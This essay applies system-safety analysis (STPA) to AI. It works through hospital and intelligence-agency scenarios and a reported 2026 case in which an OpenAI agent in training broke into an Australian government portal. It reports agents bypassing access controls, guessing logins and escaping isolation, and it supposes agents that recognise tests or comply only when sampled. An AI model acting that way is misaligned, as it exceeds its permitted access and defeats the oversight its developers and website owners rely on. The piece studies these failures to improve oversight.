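An off switch that works is useful only if somebody knows when to press it, has permission to, and does so in time. System safety is the engineering tradition that studies a machine together with the people and rules around it. Its best-known figure, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. In her view, an accident happens when nobody enforces a constraint the system needed, such as "no urgent patient loses her appointment without a doctor's agreement". Sometimes a part has broken, but accidents also happen when every part is working.

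Supporters hope this approach can unite the three framings of AI safety, because one analysis can cover a software fault, a manager's incentives and an AI agent that gets around its limits.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to book, move and cancel appointments in its records when patients send messages. To reduce missed appointments, managers tell the agent to cancel any booking that the patient has not confirmed by the day before. A woman who needs an urgent heart scan is away from home without her phone. The text-message service delivers the reminder to her phone. The agent waits until the deadline, cancels the scan and gives the slot to someone else.

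Reliability is how often a component meets its specification. Here the message service, the agent and the booking software were all perfectly reliable, and the patient still lost her scan. An unreliable system can also be safe. If the agent crashed every afternoon, patients would come to no harm as long as the records stayed intact and the clerks took over at once.

Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of a disaster in which no part broke. In their account, the operators insisted they had followed procedure, and investigators found no single component to blame. Engineers had made seemingly minor changes to the reactor's control rods and kept poor records of them. Other accounts differ on how far the operators broke the rules. The first international report, in 1986, blamed them heavily, while the 1992 revision put much more weight on the reactor's design.

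### STPA's four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident. The hospital's analysts would begin with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible consider unacceptable. They might list a patient's illness getting worse for lack of care, a stranger learning about someone's condition, and wasted clinic time. They then look for hazards that could lead to those losses:

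- An urgent patient has no appointment, and no member of staff knows.
- The agent can open records that it doesn't need.
- The agent changes records faster than staff can check them.

The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out, such as "staff must always know when an urgent patient has no appointment". They also specify what must happen if someone breaks the constraint, for instance that a nurse phones the patient within an hour.

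Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Managers set the rules for the clerks and the agent. The clerks can pause the agent and undo its edits, and the agent controls the records. As feedback, the clerks receive a list of edits and the managers receive monthly figures.

Everyone in the diagram acts on beliefs about what they control. Analysts call these beliefs a process model, and they can be wrong even when the information is accurate. For example, missed appointments might fall by half, and the managers might conclude that reminders are working, when the agent has cancelled the bookings of people who did not reply. The diagram would also show that complaints go to an office that never contacts the clerks.

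The analysts then take each control action and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. STPA has four categories, which apply to people as well as software:

| How the action is unsafe | The agent cancels an appointment | A clerk pauses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | It leaves bookings in place for a clinic that has closed | The clerk lets it carry on cancelling the wrong scans |
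| Taking it causes harm | It cancels an urgent scan because the patient did not reply | The pause comes halfway through moving a clinic, and some patients have lost their old slots but have no new ones |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It cancels the old slot before it has secured a new one | The pause comes after hundreds of cancellation letters have gone out |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | It cancels ten weeks of treatment for a patient who will be away for one | The clerk restarts the agent before anyone has found the fault |

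The final step is to work out loss scenarios, the ways each unsafe action could come about or a correct action could fail to help. For example, the clerk who pauses the agent too late may have seen the problem but needed a manager's permission. The list of edits may have reached her late or described the cancellations as "updates". She may have pressed the button promptly while the supplier's website was down. Or the pause may have worked, but the agent had already passed 200 letters to a mail system that went on sending them.

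Suppose the agent misreads a notice about a clinic changing buildings and starts cancelling $r$ appointments a minute. If staff take $t_1$ minutes to notice, $t_2$ to decide and $t_3$ to stop it, the number of wrong cancellations is

$$N = r(t_1 + t_2 + t_3).$$

As many as 460 patients could lose their appointments if the agent cancels 10 a minute, a list of its edits comes out every 30 minutes, clerks wait 15 minutes for permission to pause it, and the pause takes one minute to work. If clerks can pause the agent without asking, the number falls to 310. If the hospital also limits the agent to one cancellation a minute, the number falls to 31, even though neither change makes the agent better at reading notices.

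### From design to retirement

The hospital would need to repeat the analysis as the agent moves through its lifecycle, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout. People who hold different framings would have different questions at each stage:

| Stage | Engineering | Governance | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which edits can the agent make without a clerk? | Who decided how long a patient can safely wait? | Can it change its own permissions or logs? |
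| Development | Does it cope with unusual or malicious messages? | Did testers include patients who write little English? | Does it obey a stop command in tests it does not recognise as tests? |
| Deployment | Do this hospital's records resemble those in the tests? | Who can delay the launch, and do patients know about the agent? | Can staff stop it and restore the records without its help? |
| Operation | Do errors rise after an update? | Which patients lose appointments most often, and who puts it right? | Has it got around a limit, and did anyone notice? |
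| Retirement | Are the records complete when it stops? | Who keeps the logs for patients who complain later? | Has every copy stopped, and has its access ended? |

The last column is a small-scale check for weaknesses that would matter far more in a powerful system than in an appointment agent, which will not disempower humanity.

The stages also depend on each other. If the hospital dismisses the clerks who can run bookings by hand, it may be unable to retire the agent five years later, even if the logs contain clear evidence that it should. Someone therefore has to plan for the agent's retirement during design, even though keeping a manual system looks like a waste of money at that point.

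### How the approach reached AI

Raji and Dobbe compared three of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with failures in real products. One was the 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment, so the car had what AI researchers call safe interruptibility. But federal investigators found that he relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits. The car monitored his use of the steering wheel, which was not an effective way to keep him engaged. In STPA's terms, his process model was wrong and he did not take a needed control action.

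Raji and Dobbe's medical example is Watson, an IBM system that was supposed to advise doctors on cancer treatment. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law barred Watson from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe add that it could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment in 2018, and they suggest that this helped to end the project. But the article they cite for the project's end dates from 2017, so the drug cannot have been the reason the hospital gave up. The case still shows the risk of building a system around a substitute for the real task.

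The paper is a short workshop study of a few chosen cases, so it cannot show how often accidents have organisational causes. Raji and Dobbe use them to argue that researchers should learn from real deployments and examine how engineers build and maintain systems, as well as the theory behind them. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, which Dobbe co-wrote, calls the same difficulty a "sociotechnical gap" between what society needs and what technology can support.

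In his 2025 policy brief, Dobbe criticizes the International AI Safety Report for endorsing system safety in one section but leaving it out of the executive summary. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. If safety depends on the whole system in use, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing what it will be used for, such as booking hospital appointments or trading shares. But a developer can still make a model less likely to follow malicious instructions, which would help in both uses.

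In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to testing and proposed evaluating AI in three layers. Capability tests examine the system's outputs, such as whether the hospital agent can tell an urgent message from a routine one. Human-interaction tests examine what happens when people use the system, such as whether clerks notice a wrong cancellation in a confidently worded summary. Studies of systemic impact examine wider effects, such as whether older patients across a region wait longer because they answer texts more slowly. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations were in the capability layer.

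The layers and STPA serve different purposes. An analyst using STPA might suspect that clerks will stop checking the agent's work, and a human-interaction test could then measure whether they do. The layers also cover harms that no single control action causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that Weidinger's categories of harm include economic inequality and the energy used to train models.

### An AI agent that looks for bomb plots

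*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to people losing control of an AI system. STAMP is Leveson's underlying theory of accidents. The paper examines a simple arrangement in which people oversee a system containing an AI, receive information about it and send it instructions. For each part of this loop, it identifies ways the AI could make control fail, and it provides a table of causes for other analysts to use as prompts.

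Many of these causes do not require the AI to misbehave. An organisation may depend on a system too heavily to switch it off. Regulators may relax a rule after several years without an incident because they mistake luck for proof that the rule was unnecessary. Other causes involve overseers with a wrong process model. They think the AI behaved well in tests because it shares their goals, when it did so only because it recognised the tests.

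To try out the table, Barrett and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowd, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and can change the agent's instructions. In one scenario, the agent has learned to value privacy so highly that it does not flag conversations that would identify people. In another, it predicts which conversations the overseers will sample and follows their instructions only in those.

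The overseers can also cause the danger themselves, so perfect obedience would not make this system safe. Suppose they order the agent to flag every use of a common word. It ignores the order because the false alarms would overwhelm the human analysts, and the overseers then force it to comply. The agent was right to disobey, but to the overseers it might look much like an agent that was protecting a terrorist.

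The study covers only a system in operation, though its list of lifecycle stages also includes updates and decommissioning. It leaves out groups of AI agents, malicious people, and the managers and regulators above the overseers. Barrett and colleagues do not claim to have found every cause or to have shown that STPA works better than other methods. They also leave open whether their framework would apply to AI more capable than people. They found the framework easy to use, but they were applying their own table to a case they had invented. The framework would be more convincing if independent analysts used it on a real system and found a hazard that the operators had missed.

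### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case, an AI company whose engineers use its own agent to write internal software. They looked for ways staff could lose control of the changes the agent makes. Sean Fillingham worked on both studies, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

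The researchers modelled a typical company using published safety policies, risk reports and laws. They assumed it already monitored the agent, restricted its access and had people review its code. They then applied three methods in parallel. In one, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts read an organisation's plans and record what is missing from the control structure.

This identified about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model but do not say who holds it. A senior safety officer can approve internal use before a full audit is complete, but no document names anyone who can narrow that use afterwards. The documents also do not say who must send the incident reports required by California's SB 53. A company may well have people in these roles without publishing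 the fact, so outsiders cannot tell from a gap in the documents whether a role is unfilled.

For the STPA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked and reduced to about 30 general types. In one, the safety team, like the hospital clerk, makes the right decision too late. It shuts the agent down only after the agent has done harm, because the approval procedure was slow or the warning was waiting in a queue. In the published accounts of monitoring that give a figure, a person sees a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the event.

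The other method, FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), is used to study how small, ordinary variations in people's work combine. As staff get busier and trust the agent more, they may grant exceptions to its restrictions, remove alerts that never find anything and spend less time on each review. Each decision may be sensible, but together they weaken every safeguard. Three independent checks that each miss 1% of dangerous changes let one in a million through, but if each comes to miss 10%, one in 1,000 gets through.

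The FRAM analysis also suggested that human review may be less independent than it looks. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may only check that the code matches it. Over time, the agent writes more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its later work. Safeguards can also become outdated as soon as the company replaces the model with a more capable one.

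Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they have not shown that any of these things happen in a real company. They acknowledge that other analysts might draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They also report discarding two FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was an ordinary software-quality problem.

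Their main recommendation is that companies regularly report both what their controls are and how well they are working. Useful figures would include the time between an alert and someone acting on it, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Auditors would see the details in confidence, while the public would see only summaries that did not help attackers. Outsiders could then detect a gradual decline in the controls that would not show up in a published safety policy.

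### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues reviewed research on past disasters rather than running a hazard analysis, and found six recurring problems. Organisations misjudge risk, reward the wrong behaviour, constantly rush, suppress bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are, and leave operators to take the blame.

Silicon Valley Bank is the paper's example of suppressed bad news. The bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would threaten the bank's bond investments, and staff responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

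Their example of poor risk perception is an American system that used past healthcare costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the system underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that using costs to measure illness would cause it.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that organisations can fix such problems by adding a checklist or appointing an official critic. In experiments, devil's advocates had little effect when their colleagues knew they were only playing a part. In 1986, several engineers warned repeatedly against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but they had no power to stop the launch, and the shuttle exploded.

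A more promising example comes from the technology industry itself. At large websites, reliability engineers agree an "error budget" for downtime with management in advance. If the target is 99.9% availability, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once that time is used up, the engineers can delay new features until the service is stable. Managers can overrule them, but this is deliberately made difficult.

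The hospital could similarly decide before launch that it will pause the agent if two urgent patients lose appointments in a month. A clerk would then not have to persuade a manager who wants to keep it running. Kroll and colleagues note that reliability engineers accept some failure, while safety engineers try to prevent defined losses altogether. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep websites running, but they may not have one to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

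Kroll and colleagues chose disasters in which researchers had already found organisational causes, so they cannot say how many rushed and secretive organisations never have a disaster, or how much the changes they recommend would reduce the risk. They present their list as incomplete and admit that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more study.

### Who chooses the losses

Everything in an STPA analysis follows from the list of losses. If the hospital's managers wrote the list alone, they might include wasted clinic time but not the wages a patient loses when she travels to a cancelled appointment. The six losses in the study of the coding agent are all losses to the company rather than to anyone outside it: trade secrets, ethical standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing and control of its software.

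Carlucci and colleagues defend this choice by saying that society is a separate, higher-level system with its own losses, and that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too vague to be useful. Separating them is reasonable in a diagram, but a company that relied on this list alone could protect its trade secrets well and overlook a danger to the public.

Defenders can also say that STPA makes analysts write the losses down at the start, where others can object to them. The list need not be limited to business interests, and Barrett and colleagues mention extinction and economic collapse as possible entries. But this helps patients only if they can see the list and the hospital has to listen to their objections. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the American AI industry which found that companies usually consulted people late, mainly to collect commercially useful concerns, and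 rarely included people who were affected by a product but did not use it. Deciding whose losses count is a governance question that the analysis cannot settle.

### Hazards without probabilities

Suppose the hospital's analysts find 40 hazards and have money to deal with five. STPA gives no probabilities, so they can't use it to choose the five. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked. They argue that estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were, and that ranking should wait for someone with access to a company's incident records. For catastrophic loss of control, there are no past cases to count and no agreed way to divide the path to it into steps whose probabilities analysts could estimate.

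Often the hospital would not need a probability. Making the agent reserve a new slot before it gives up the old one takes little effort and removes a hazard, however rare. For other hazards, the hospital could do as the American military does and rank them by severity and by how much the software can do without a person. It could also revise the ranking after a few months of incident reports.

These replies work less well for expensive precautions against rare catastrophes, such as delaying a powerful model for a year. People with very different estimates of extinction risk could agree on every hazard in a diagram and still disagree about the delay.

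There is also little evidence about how much STPA reduces harm from AI. Barrett and colleagues report that in other industries, analysts using STPA have found hazards that less structured methods missed. A longer list of hazards is useful, but it does not show that accidents fell, and some of the hazards may never matter.

### When the system studies its controllers

Safety engineers developed these methods mostly for machines such as boilers, which cannot know who is monitoring them, and for people doing their best under pressure. A capable AI agent, however, might learn how its overseers work and adapt to them. Carlucci and colleagues state that FRAM's assumptions would fail if an agent were deliberately trying to evade monitoring.

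Barrett and colleagues reply that STPA was designed for systems that include people, who can also deceive and know when someone is watching. They add that a chief executive can control an organisation of thousands whose combined intelligence exceeds her own. But employees have different interests and can report each other, while a thousand copies of one model may share the same fault. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ greatly from people in speed and in how widely it can deceive.

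STPA allows for deception. Both studies include scenarios in which the AI misleads its overseers, and analysts can respond by finding information that the AI cannot alter. For example, a hospital clerk could phone 300 randomly chosen patients a month to check their appointments. By the 3/n rule, if 1% of the agent's edits are wrong, the clerk has about a 95% chance of reaching at least one affected patient. This works even if the agent falsifies its own reports, as long as it cannot predict whom the clerk will call. The calls would probably miss a single harmful act that the agent had waited months to carry out.

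Some AI systems may be impossible to control, in which case no control structure would keep them safe. Barrett and colleagues answer that the analysis could still help designers realise this and decide not to build them. Designers would first have to recognise that a control that looks adequate in a diagram would fail in use, which would be harder if the system misled its overseers.

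## One incident examined under all three framings

This incident is real, unlike the cases of the hospital's appointment agent and the bomb-plot monitor. In June 2026 an AI agent got into non-public files behind a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an experimental model, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, but it found a way into the files when it had trouble finding the figure.

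Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The portal held totals for the use of medical services, and OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

### What happened and who knew

On 23 November an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based largely on the Guardian's reporting, adds some of the later steps. In Australian eastern time, the main events were:

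| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old training runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff read the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber-security |
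| About 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, makes the incident public |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |

News reports usually date the break-in to 18 June, which is correct in UTC, and count 84 days until the email. In Australian time, the break-in happened on 19 June, 83 days before the email.

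OpenAI found the incident only because it went back through billions of earlier runs after its agents attacked the software-sharing site Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's public statement, which names three other Australian bodies. At a New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool to obtain configuration data and system logs. At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, agents tried to bypass access controls but failed.

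OpenAI's account changed between its September email and its public statement. In the email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In the statement, less than three weeks later, it said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or it may have used "credentials" in two senses. The government's full review might settle this, but ministers have published only its recommendations, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons.

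### The limit that was missing

An engineer would notice that nothing outside the model reliably enforced the agent's most important limit. OpenAI meant the model to use only public information, but it could send requests to live websites. It was an internal model running without the full set of safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

By late October, OpenAI had disabled live internet access during training. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the company's most advanced models now train on a stored version of the web. A model cannot break into a government server by reading a saved copy of its pages, so this change removes the hazard by design. The US military ranks that kind of safeguard first in its order of preference.

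A model that reads saved copies of web pages can still break out of its isolated environment. The model that reached a public chatbot on 20 September was supposed to be offline. According to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, OpenAI never established the model's exact route, but it found and fixed several weaknesses before it resumed isolated training on 1 October. Isolation can also make testing less realistic, because customers will use finished agents on the live web, where websites refuse requests in ways that a saved copy may not reproduce.

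A fairly simple test could have revealed the problem in June. Engineers could build an imitation statistics portal, put the figure only in a restricted area, leave a weakness in the restriction and ask the agent for the figure. The agent would pass if it reported that the figure was not public. The weakness is necessary because a test with an unbreakable restriction can't show whether the agent would respect one it could bypass.

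However, such tests could not have replaced a barrier around the model. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean results would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 1,000. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if a billion of them had offered the same opportunity to break in, that rate would have meant a million break-ins. The agent might also have recognised the imitation portal as a test.

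The portal also needed better limits. Access controls held at the Institute of Health and Welfare but failed at Services Australia, so the outcome depended partly on the website. In 2024 the national auditor had judged Services Australia's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber-security incidents only "partly effective", as IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* describes, though that audit was not about this portal. In May 2026, weeks before the break-in, the government ordered all its agencies to fix long-neglected security basics because AI was speeding up attacks, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

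### Who owed notice to whom

Most people would say OpenAI owed Services Australia a prompt warning, but Australian law apparently did not require one. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

The public found out 97 days after the break-in. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in the government. The remaining 14 passed after the government was told. OpenAI's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), concedes that the company should have handled its response better. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Sydney hearing that it had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial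 information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported. Early notice may be wrong, as the change in OpenAI's account of the credentials shows, but a victim can correct errors later and can't patch a weakness until someone tells it about the weakness.

The choice of inbox made things worse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, so the company had access to senior people. The government left the email unread for 35 hours. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not get in touch for 12 days.

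If California's 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents had applied from 12 August, Services Australia would have had its warning by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did, but the limit would not have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI didn't know about the incident.

The remedies so far are mostly promises. OpenAI has apologised, extended its review of old runs back to November 2025, and promised to notify victims immediately in future. It also offered a task force with independent Australian members and credits for defensive software, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety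 standards and criminal penalties*. Since the police did not investigate, their answer does not establish the same article's claim that the agent broke no current law.

The government's plans go further than the text it has published. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Ministers have announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties, and legislation will follow in 2027. They are also considering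 a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Services Australia was one of the agencies that carried out the review, so it helped judge its own performance. Marles said the report shows the country has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". That may be true, but Albanese had promised that investigators would find out why government systems missed the break-in, and the public has not seen the answer.

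### Is it evidence about larger losses of control?

For a short time, OpenAI failed to constrain its agent. Nobody tried to correct or stop the agent, because nobody knew what it was doing, so we can't tell from the incident whether it would have resisted. The harm was small, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor".

Someone worried about existential risk would still find the incident informative, because they expect capable agents to acquire access they were not given, since access helps with almost any goal. In this case the goal was to find a figure about skin medicines, and OpenAI says the agent was still looking for it when it went through the portal's source code. Albanese said the agent would not accept the website's repeated refusals, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. In the same report, Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge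 calls the case a possible significant escalation from other recent incidents.

Incidents at other companies make it harder to blame the Australia hack on OpenAI's bad luck alone. According to an AFP report in the Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, Anthropic's models got into three organisations during tests, and Google's Gemini hacked several systems by guessing login details.

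The sceptical reading is that a program with too much internet access broke into a badly secured website. Kwon told the hearing that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". OpenAI said in its email that the model had deleted nothing and had not set up lasting access, a step that might be expected of a system trying to gather power. Ordinary hacking tools also find and exploit weaknesses, and nobody thinks those tools have goals. On this reading, the incident is a good reason to fix networks and websites but provides little evidence about the risk of human extinction.

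Kwon has an obvious interest in making the breach sound ordinary, but an unsophisticated break-in that nobody asked for and neither side noticed for weeks still suggests that more capable agents would not need much ingenuity to cause trouble. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that when a member of the inquiry asked whether an OpenAI model could breach water, gas or oil facilities, Kwon answered "we don't know", because it would depend on each operator's security.

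How much the incident should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising it would have been if the existential-risk argument were wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI. They would have given an incident like this a 90% chance of happening if that is where things are heading, and 60% if it isn't, since careless network settings could produce one in either case. Their new estimate should be

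$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 7.3\%.$$

The inputs are invented, but the modest rise seems about right. The incident supports the premise that agents will overstep their authority to finish a task. It provides almost no evidence for the later premises that such agents would resist correction and that people would fail to stop them for good.

### One control structure

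An analyst using STPA would put both organisations in one diagram. OpenAI controls the agent, which sends requests to the portal. Services Australia controls what the portal allows. Ministers and regulators set rules for both, and the public can hold them to account through parliament, the press and elections. The failures fall at different stages of two lifecycles, because the agent was still in development while the portal was already in operation:

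| Party | What went wrong | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It gave a model with reduced safeguards access to live websites | Agent's design |
| OpenAI | It noticed the break-in only when it reviewed old runs | Agent's development |
| Agent | It went around a restriction instead of reporting that it could not find the figure | Agent's development |
| Services Australia | It left a weakness in the portal and did not detect the break-in | Portal's operation |
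| OpenAI and Services Australia | They had no fast way to reach each other | Agent's development and portal's operation |
| Ministers and regulators | They had set no deadline for telling the victim | Agent's development |
| Public | People had no information with which to hold anyone to account | Portal's operation |

The agent had no deployment stage, since OpenAI never meant to release this model. Laws that apply only once a product is on sale would have missed it, and so would a customer complaints system. An engineer might treat training as the stage where mistakes are harmless, while someone in the governance framing usually starts with a product in use. The diagram shows that training on the live web was already a form of use for website owners. Australia may be heading towards a rule that reflects this. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* reports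 that one duty under consideration would require companies to maintain safety controls at every stage of a model's development and use.

The diagram also highlights the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age, the agent tried there first and then moved on to Services Australia. An engineer looking at the institute's website would call this a success, because the access controls worked. A lawyer would see no breach to report. Someone studying loss of control would see a sign of persistence, but only if the record reached them. When both organisations appear in the same diagram, the institute's refusal of access looks like the earliest available warning. As far as is known, only the agent received it, but it should also have gone to a person at OpenAI who could stop the run.

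Neither organisation could easily have recognised the break-in on its own. OpenAI had records of the agent's requests but did not always know what a website's owner allowed. It said in its statement that it is still unclear how much of the Victorian health data should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. Services Australia knew its own rules but did not know that an AI agent was looking for a figure about skin medicines. If agents in training had to identify their developer with every request, a website owner who noticed odd behaviour could at least contact the right company, although this would not stop an agent that hid its identity.

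These findings are useful but modest. A good investigator with the timeline and the four agencies' accounts could have reached them without STPA. They were also found by working backwards from a known accident, which is much easier than spotting the danger in May. The diagram helped by showing the refusals at one agency, the break-in at another and the missing rule together. None of the three framings gives its users much reason to look at all three at once.

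It is unclear whether OpenAI told the agent not to bypass restrictions, so we cannot tell whether it disobeyed or simply lacked an instruction. It is also unclear whether training rewarded the agent for that run. If the agent found the figure and was rewarded for it, OpenAI may have strengthened the behaviour it now wants to remove. Outsiders would also need the full review to divide the blame fairly between OpenAI, which let the agent out, and the agency, which failed to block it.

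### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before they continue frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the use would be training itself, which fits the Medicare incident better than a check before release.

For June's training runs, OpenAI would have had to argue that its agents could not enter systems without permission, and to support each step of that argument. A reviewer could then have asked what prevented an agent from sending commands to a live website, and an appeal to intentions would have been a poor answer. The September escape shows that even the claim that a model is offline needs evidence.

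The proposal would therefore cover the engineering concern directly. It would also cover loss of control during training if the case dealt with models that recognise tests or hide their behaviour. Existing methods may not provide convincing evidence about such models, and the requirement would then amount to a pause. Kwon seemed to accept that possibility when he told the Sydney hearing that developers must be ready to slow down or stop if safety does not keep pace with capabilities (m24.ru, *OpenAI усилила контроль за интернет-доступом ИИ после инцидента в Австралии*).

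A safety case for training would leave out much of the governance concern. It would not ensure that Services Australia was told someone had entered its portal or that anyone harmed was compensated, and it would not stop a benefits office from using a discriminatory model years later. Who judged the case would also matter. If OpenAI could approve its own argument, the requirement would add paperwork to a decision the company already makes. An independent regulator with the power to reject the case could have kept the agent off the live web in June, but only if its review had covered websites as well as weapons.
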